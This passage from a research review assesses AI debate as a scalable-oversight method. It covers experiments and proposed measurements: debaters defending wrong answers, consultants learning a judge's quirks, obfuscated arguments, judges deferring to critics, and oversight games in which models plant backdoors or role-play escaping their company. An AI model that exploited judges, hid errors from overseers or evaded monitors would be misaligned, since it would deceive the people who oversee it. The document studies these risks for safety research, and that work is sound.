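A four-point gain is small for a debater that beats its earlier version more than 80% of the time. Most of what it learned must have helped it defend wrong answers almost as much as correct ones.

Arnesen and colleagues then looked for the source of debate's advantage by changing what the judge saw. The accuracies below are averages over several stages of training.

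| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate, even though neither consultant saw the other's case. The judge was as accurate after debates with one turn each, in which nobody could reply, as after debates with two. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant benefit from three turns over one. Either these debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge ignored their refutations.

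Training did change the use of evidence. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this decline was barely statistically significant. Nearly all the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated ones from its first.

The debater's skills also carried over to another judge better than the consultant's did. The debater's win rates at different stages of training were almost the same whether the trained judge or an ordinary GPT-4o decided the debates, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultant was only 0.51, which suggests it had partly learned quirks of the judge it trained against. However, two OpenAI models may share weaknesses, so agreement between them doesn't prove the debater's arguments were sound.

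These results support debate on questions where arguing better mainly means choosing better quotations. They provide little evidence about debates where the honest side must refute a lie, because refutation made almost no difference. Arnesen and colleagues also accept that stronger models might discover confusing strategies, such as obfuscated arguments.

### Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts

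In 2026, Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating many drafts and selecting those that did best with the judge, because real training runs are expensive and hard to interpret. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes".

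Selection draws *n* drafts at random from the pool and keeps the best, so it is stronger when *n* is larger. A draft ranked *r* from the bottom in a pool of *N* has a (*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n* chance of being selected. In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance with one draw and a 33% chance with 20. The critic's drafts are selected in the same way, but the best critique is the one that most lowers the judge's score. The team could therefore increase the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

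Without a critic, stronger selection always made the proposer more convincing, but not always more accurate. Accuracy fell on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and rose by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Whether a more convincing proposer is also more accurate can therefore depend on the task, even with the same proposer and judge.

Adding a critic removed the decline on the programming problems. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On formal proofs, it lowered accuracy and made the proposer more convincing. The gains on the programming problems and puzzles were larger than those from giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

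Selecting the critic's strongest attacks made almost no further difference to accuracy. Accuracy should have risen if greater skill mainly helped the critic find real errors, and fallen if it mainly helped the critic discredit correct solutions. The two effects may have cancelled out, or both may have been too small to detect in 28 questions. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores across extra critiques helped a lot, but choosing the harshest critique usually added little.

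One programming problem was to find how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer's formula was wrong. A weak critique used three points in a row, starting from the middle, as a test case and gave the answer as 6, which matched the formula, so the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 for the same case and declared the formula refuted, which reduced the judge's estimate to zero. The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

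Arcadia describes the stronger critique as having successfully computed a counterexample. The critique did choose a case where the formula fails, but its arithmetic was also wrong. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict rewarded it anyway, and would have rewarded the same kind of mistake in an attack on a correct formula.

The team had also turned off Claude's hidden reasoning to save money, so a critic often named several flaws, retracted them, and only then found a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could reason before writing might gain more from selection.

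Elasky and Nakasako found that choosing the best of four arguments helped debate in some settings. With GPT-5 as debater on ARC-AGI puzzles, this selection cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 14.7 percentage points, while the share in consultancy hardly changed. But in two comparisons on programming problems, selection helped consultancy about two points more than debate. They suggest that selection can help more on hard problems, where debaters more often disagree. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was capable enough.

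### Is arguing against one's beliefs a handicap?

Debate might keep favouring the truth if models always argued worse for claims they considered false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked each of four models every question five times and took the most common answer as that model's belief. They dropped any question if rewording it changed a model's answer, which left 145 of 300.

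The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The evidence for that claim is weaker than it looks. Consultants were also more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, even though they had no opponent to refute them, so the advantage doesn't depend on anyone exposing a lie. The judge's opinions may explain part of it. In the debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models argued for it. If Haiku shares most of the debaters' moral views, a model that defends its own belief is usually also defending the judge's.

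The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't measure judge accuracy. A handicap for insincere arguments would not help against a debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues found the opposite when they had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare individual arguments without telling it which ones matched the writer's beliefs. GPT-5 rated arguments against a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the other side more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate accounts, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. Another possibility is that the models put more work into positions that were harder for them to defend. Either way, if a judge rewards elaborate arguments, arguing against its own beliefs could be an advantage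 for a model rather than the supposed handicap.

The debaters also adapted to the judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, then let the model choose a side. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely argued against their own views when they had no description of the judge. A debater trained to win would have more incentive to side with the judge.

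Speaking order also had a large effect. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and speaking simultaneously. The two findings are compatible, because if the honest side speaks second half the time, a bias towards the second speaker helps and hurts it equally often. The bias can therefore decide many individual debates without changing average accuracy.

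### Why a rising curve may turn down

Judge accuracy may rise with debater skill at first and fall later. Poor debaters can easily win more often by finding obvious evidence they had missed, which usually helps the honest side more. Once both sides present all the evidence they can find, they may only be able to improve further by exploiting the judge or making arguments whose errors the opponent can't locate.

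A model's debate ratings might start at 1,000 when it argues for correct answers and 900 when it argues for wrong ones, then rise to 1,200 and 1,000 as it learns to find evidence. Judge accuracy would rise from 64% to 76%. If the gap then widened by another 100 points, accuracy would reach 85%. If the model instead learned tricks that brought both ratings to 1,300, accuracy would fall to 50%. Someone who had only the first two measurements would have no warning of this drop.

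Existing results contain hints of such a limit. Arnesen and colleagues consider the link between skill and accuracy in Khan and colleagues' data ambiguous among the strongest debaters, which are at GPT-4's level. In Arcadia's experiments, accuracy began to dip in some runs with a critic as selection of the proposer grew stronger. The team says this might be an early sign of judge exploitation, but the estimates are least certain where selection is strongest.

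In the 2026 runs where Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against a judge, accuracy rose and then clearly fell with longer training, but only when the proposer had no opponent. It fell even though the judge had been told to ignore persuasive language and warned that the proposer might cite results that didn't exist. Measurements that stopped at the peak would have suggested that training against this judge was safe. The runs with a critic suggest that an opponent can at least delay the decline.

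RLHF gives models a tendency towards honesty, which may also have made the curves look better than they should. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers repeat the tests with models trained only to be helpful.

A reader of a post about Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study proposed a more demanding test. Researchers would train a consultant to be convincing but add a small reward for bad answers. If the consultant still became more honest, that would be evidence that the training itself favoured honesty, and not just that the model had started out honest. The same test would work for two debaters, with a small bonus for winning with a wrong answer.

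## Where the breaking point lies and how it could be measured

The point where debate stops favouring the correct answer depends on the dishonest debater, its opponent, the judge and the rules, so no single level of skill marks it. A debater that hides an error in a 200-step calculation will usually beat an opponent that has time to check 50 steps and lose to one that can check all 200. It may also lose to the weaker opponent if the rules allow only 20 steps, or if the judge knows enough to notice the error.

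The breaking point also depends on the standard of comparison. In a debate between two answers, a coin toss is right half the time, so debate favours the correct answer when judge accuracy is above 50%. But if a judge is right 70% of the time alone and 60% of the time after a debate, the debate has made the judge less accurate even though it still favours the correct answer.

### How failures combine

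To expose a lie, the opponent must find the error and show it to the judge, who must then give it proper weight. If, for illustration, each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the opponent exposes the lie 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. If the success rate of any one step drops to 40%, this falls to 32%.

In practice, the steps probably aren't independent, because an error that is hard to find is often hard to explain. With success rates of 40%, 90% and 90%, the opponent could expose between 20% and 40% of lies, depending on how much the failures overlap. Experimenters can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only in debates where the previous step succeeded. They would count how often the opponent finds the error, how often it explains an error it has found, and how often the judge accepts an explained correction. The product of these three rates equals the share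 of lies exposed.

How good the honest side must be at one step depends on how good it is at the other two. Suppose an unexposed lie always wins. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the third must succeed at least 62% of the time for the correct answer to win half the debates. If they each succeed 80% of the time, the third must succeed at least 78% of the time. If they each succeed 70% of the time, the correct answer wins only 49% of debates even when the third step always succeeds.

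A low exposure rate defeats debate only if the judge also tends to believe unexposed lies. If the judge instead guesses at random whenever the lie goes unexposed, an exposure rate of 32% still produces 66% correct verdicts.

### Predicting oversight from general capability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to predict how well one model can oversee another from their general capabilities. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. Each model has a separate Elo rating for each role. They measure general capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot's answer is better.

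They model the relationship as a line with two bends. Below a general rating of *g*₁, a model is too weak to play the game, so its game rating stays flat at *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, the game rating is *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), where *g* is the general rating and α is the number of game rating points gained for each extra point of general rating. Above *g*₂ the game rating is flat again because extra intelligence no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

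The first test of this used a simple game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 can always win, and the ratings levelled off once the models found this strategy.

Whether oversight breaks down depends on where the overseer's and the Houdini's ratings level off as each becomes more intelligent. If the overseer's rating stops at 1,300 and the Houdini's at 1,500, even the best overseer wins only 24% of the time against the strongest Houdinis. If these limits are reversed, the best overseer wins at least 76% of the time against any Houdini, so oversight never breaks down if the overseer is strong enough.

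### What the 51.7% figure means

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. The whole chain succeeds only if every check does. For a total gap of 400 general points, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success in debate, where each check succeeds if the judge picks the correct answer. The estimates for the other three games are much lower:

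- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer
- 10.0% for finding backdoors, meaning hidden malicious behaviour, in computer code
- 9.4% for a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape from its company

These figures make debate look about four to five times as reliable as the alternatives, but much of that lead comes from the rules of the games. A judge who guesses is right in half of single debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate approaches 50%.

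The 51.7% is also an estimate, not the accuracy of any judge in the experiment. A chain of two checks that each succeed 72% of the time would have about the same chance of succeeding at both. A 400-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven, but the models in the study differed by at most 274 points. The estimate therefore extends the fitted lines beyond the range of the data and assumes neither line levels off.

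### What general capability leaves out

In the backdoor game, Houdini ratings climbed steeply with general capability while Guard ratings barely rose. The more capable models were only better at writing backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape the Guard. Someone forecasting from the ratings alone would mistake this improvement in programming for an improvement in deception, and conclude that deception improves faster than detection.

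In debate, the study counts both debaters as the Houdini, including the honest one, so it has no separate measure of how well a model defends wrong answers. The debaters' mostly flat ratings could mean that no relevant skill improved, or that stronger models got better at both hiding and finding errors and the two effects cancelled out. In the second case, debate would start to fail as soon as the honest side fell behind at finding errors, and the flat ratings would not have predicted the failure.

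The data are also thin. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one of these, BoolQ, judges did not clearly improve with capability either. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. The researchers instructed the models to deceive but did not train them to. They write that models trained to behave adversarially would be a more realistic test, but they couldn't train the proprietary ones.

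### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured more specific abilities. A proposer attempted competitive programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which weights a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. Plain accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge that approves everything. On Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions, such a judge would have scored 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the solution on its own in a sample of debates that it decided correctly.

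| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solved alone | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
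| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic could classify solutions better than a judge that saw only the solution. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. The judge's own success at solving problems did not predict whether debate would help. The debater in every pair was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that did not predict it either.

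In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect become as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but no better. Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. Removing further exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

The study hypothesises, from only five pairs, that debate helps if the critic classifies answers better than the judge and the judge checks the criticism instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone.

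### Checking or rubber-stamping

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, which brought the number of comparisons to eight. Debate did better than consultancy in five of them, but in one of the five it led only because consultancy's one-sided persuasion lowered the judge's score. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after debates and 0.682 after consultancies, but debate gave it no improvement over the 0.750 it scored when it saw only the proposed solution. Qwen3-4B scored lower on mathematics after debates (0.575) than with the solution alone (0.625).

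The update also casts doubt on how independently the judges checked the critic's arguments. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (the share of cases a judge identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues write that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the same judge's 98% checking rate, though both may be true, since the 98% covers only debates that the judge decided correctly. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would make more mistakes anyway. But if part of the drop does come from deference, a dishonest critic could exploit it.

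None of these critics had to be dishonest, and they could agree with a correct solution. One commenter on the update objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because debate judges approve and reject in more even proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had also risen in the five successful comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The experiments therefore support a condition under which a cooperative critic helps, but they don't measure how much skill a dishonest critic needs to mislead the judge.

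### Measuring each skill separately

Error-finding is the easiest skill to measure, because researchers can use solutions whose errors they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia and colleagues, contains five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts have either confirmed each long solution or marked specific errors in it. Researchers could ask a debater whether a solution is wrong and, if so, where. The test would also have to include correct solutions, since otherwise the debater could score perfectly on the first question by calling everything wrong.

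The gap between how often a model recognises a wrong solution and how often it locates the error matters more for obfuscation than either rate alone. A model that recognises 95% of wrong solutions but locates the error in only 20% of them will often detect that its opponent's argument is false without being able to show why. A model with rates of 60% and 58% is worse at recognising wrong solutions but has almost no gap.

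Expert-marked errors include only those that somebody found. To study obfuscation, researchers could instead plant errors that they alone can locate. For example, they could multiply two large secret primes and let one debater claim that the product has no factors in various ranges. Only the researchers would know which claims were false. To make the test less artificial, they could plant errors in long scientific arguments and keep the ones that capable models fail to find beforehand. Irving said in 2025 that he hoped to see more datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

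To measure overloading, researchers could give the honest debater a complete list of its opponent's errors, so that it never fails because it missed one. They would then vary the number of words it may write and the time the judge has to read. If judge accuracy rises from 55% to 85% as the limit grows from 50 words to 400, the honest debater had too few words at the lower limit. If accuracy stays at 55%, the problem is the debater's explanations or the judge. The word limits that kept debate training stable applied to both sides, so these tests should also vary each side's limit separately.

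To test the judge, researchers would write one accurate refutation and show it to every judge, while varying the length, tone or position of the dishonest case. Any change in verdicts would then come from the judge's biases. A second set of debates would contain a false but well-written objection to a correct answer. A good judge would accept the refutation and reject the objection, while a judge that defers to every critic would accept both.

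To measure misleading selection, researchers could limit the debaters to statements confirmed by software or by the researchers themselves. They would then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy after reading the same number of true statements chosen at random. Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits used this design, with pixels in place of statements.

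A combined score is still useful for comparing debate with other methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), by Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, scores a method by how much it favors truth-telling over deception. In a simplified version, a debater's reward might be the probability the judge assigns to its answer. If the reward averages 0.7 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, honesty has an advantage of 0.4. Debate reaches its breaking point when this advantage falls to zero.

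An average can hide the breaking point. If honesty has an advantage of 0.4 on 90% of questions and a disadvantage of 0.6 on the other 10%, the average advantage is still 0.3, but training would reward lies on that 10%.

### Debaters trained to win with wrong answers

Tests of separate skills can't reveal a tactic nobody has thought of, so researchers would also need to train a debater to find one. They would have it defend only wrong answers and reward it only when it wins. Otherwise it might drift towards defending correct answers, as Google DeepMind's proposer did despite its instructions.

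At regular intervals during training, the researchers would measure the judge's accuracy when the dishonest debater faces an untrained honest opponent and when it faces one trained for just as long as it has been. Accuracy would probably fall in the debates with the untrained opponent, but that would show only that practice helps. If accuracy also fell below 50% in the debates with the equally trained opponent, the dishonest side would have the easier task under those rules and with that judge. Repeating the runs with other judges and word limits would show how much each one shifts the breaking point.

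Locating the breaking point precisely takes many debates, because judge accuracy near it is close to 50%. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from 50% takes about 780 debates, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and distinguishing 51% from 50% takes nearly 20,000. Michael and colleagues' 2023 study with human judges had only 154 human debates. Most of the measurements would therefore have to use AI judges, with human judges repeating a smaller number of debates to check whether the same tactics work on people.

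A failed attack would also be hard to interpret. A dishonest debater might lose because debate is robust, or because its training went badly, as happened in the first attempt to train models under prover-estimator rules. Researchers could test the training method by using it against a judge with a known weakness, such as a strong preference for long answers. If the debater doesn't find that weakness, its failure against a better judge is little evidence that debate is robust.

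### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues outlined one on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They argue that debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of making training reward what developers want. This would also require guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

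Each of these needs different evidence. For obfuscated arguments, developers would have to show that a debater trained to build them can't get more reward from them than an honest debater gets, even if such arguments are rare in ordinary debates. They would also have to show that honest debaters can still win with the kinds of argument the system will need. The available proofs guarantee this only for stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in their parts.

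Exploration matters because training can reward or discourage only what a model tries. A model might seem honest after training because it never tried a deception that worked, and then discover one later. A separately trained attacker would help because it might find tactics the model never used. To get good human input, researchers would need to measure the systematic mistakes people make on the small questions at the end of a debate, because one consistent mistake could affect thousands of verdicts.

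These measurements would have to cover the system's skill in actual use, which may be higher than in the tests. They would also have to rule out rare failures. If the dishonest side wins none of 1,000 independent debates, researchers can be 95% confident only that it wins less than about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a system that produced 100,000 pieces of work could get about 300 false results past its judges. The case would therefore need either far more tests or a use in which a few hundred errors do no serious damage.

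*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal on problems with checkable answers, which is one prerequisite of such a case. It does not train models on that signal, and better verdicts don't guarantee that models trained on them will stay honest.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on far more capable systems

Measurements on present models would not settle whether debate can supervise systems far more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align such systems, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, discussed this for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began with superalignment, the task of making much more capable AI systems do what people intend. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment to be "beyond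 the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

Yudkowsky's claim concerns institutions, so a theorem about debate would not be enough to refute it. Someone would have to build the system the theorem describes, check that the theorem's assumptions hold, and stop if they don't, while under pressure to move quickly. *The Problem* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI progress won't stop at human level and that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be expected to end in human extinction. It gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If skill at deceiving judges improved that quickly, researchers might measure a comfortable margin and have little time to react before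 it disappeared.

In a June interview with Reed (2026), Irving predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and he doesn't assume that today's methods will keep working. His new research organisation, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected lines of research instead of relying on one method.

The theory he helped develop gives a reason to think oversight could survive such a change, because the guarantee against false answers in prover-estimator debate doesn't depend on how far the debaters surpass the judge. The guarantee still requires correct final verdicts and an estimator that knows what the prover knows. Much therefore depends on whether people can make those conditions hold for a system they don't understand, and could tell if the conditions had failed.

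A phase shift would also limit what experiments can show. Suppose judge accuracy stayed at 85% as debaters improved from student to leading expert. This would count against the view that skill always helps the liar, but it would not show what happens when debaters are more skilled than any human expert. For those debaters, the case for debate would have to rest more on proofs and on checking the proofs' assumptions directly.
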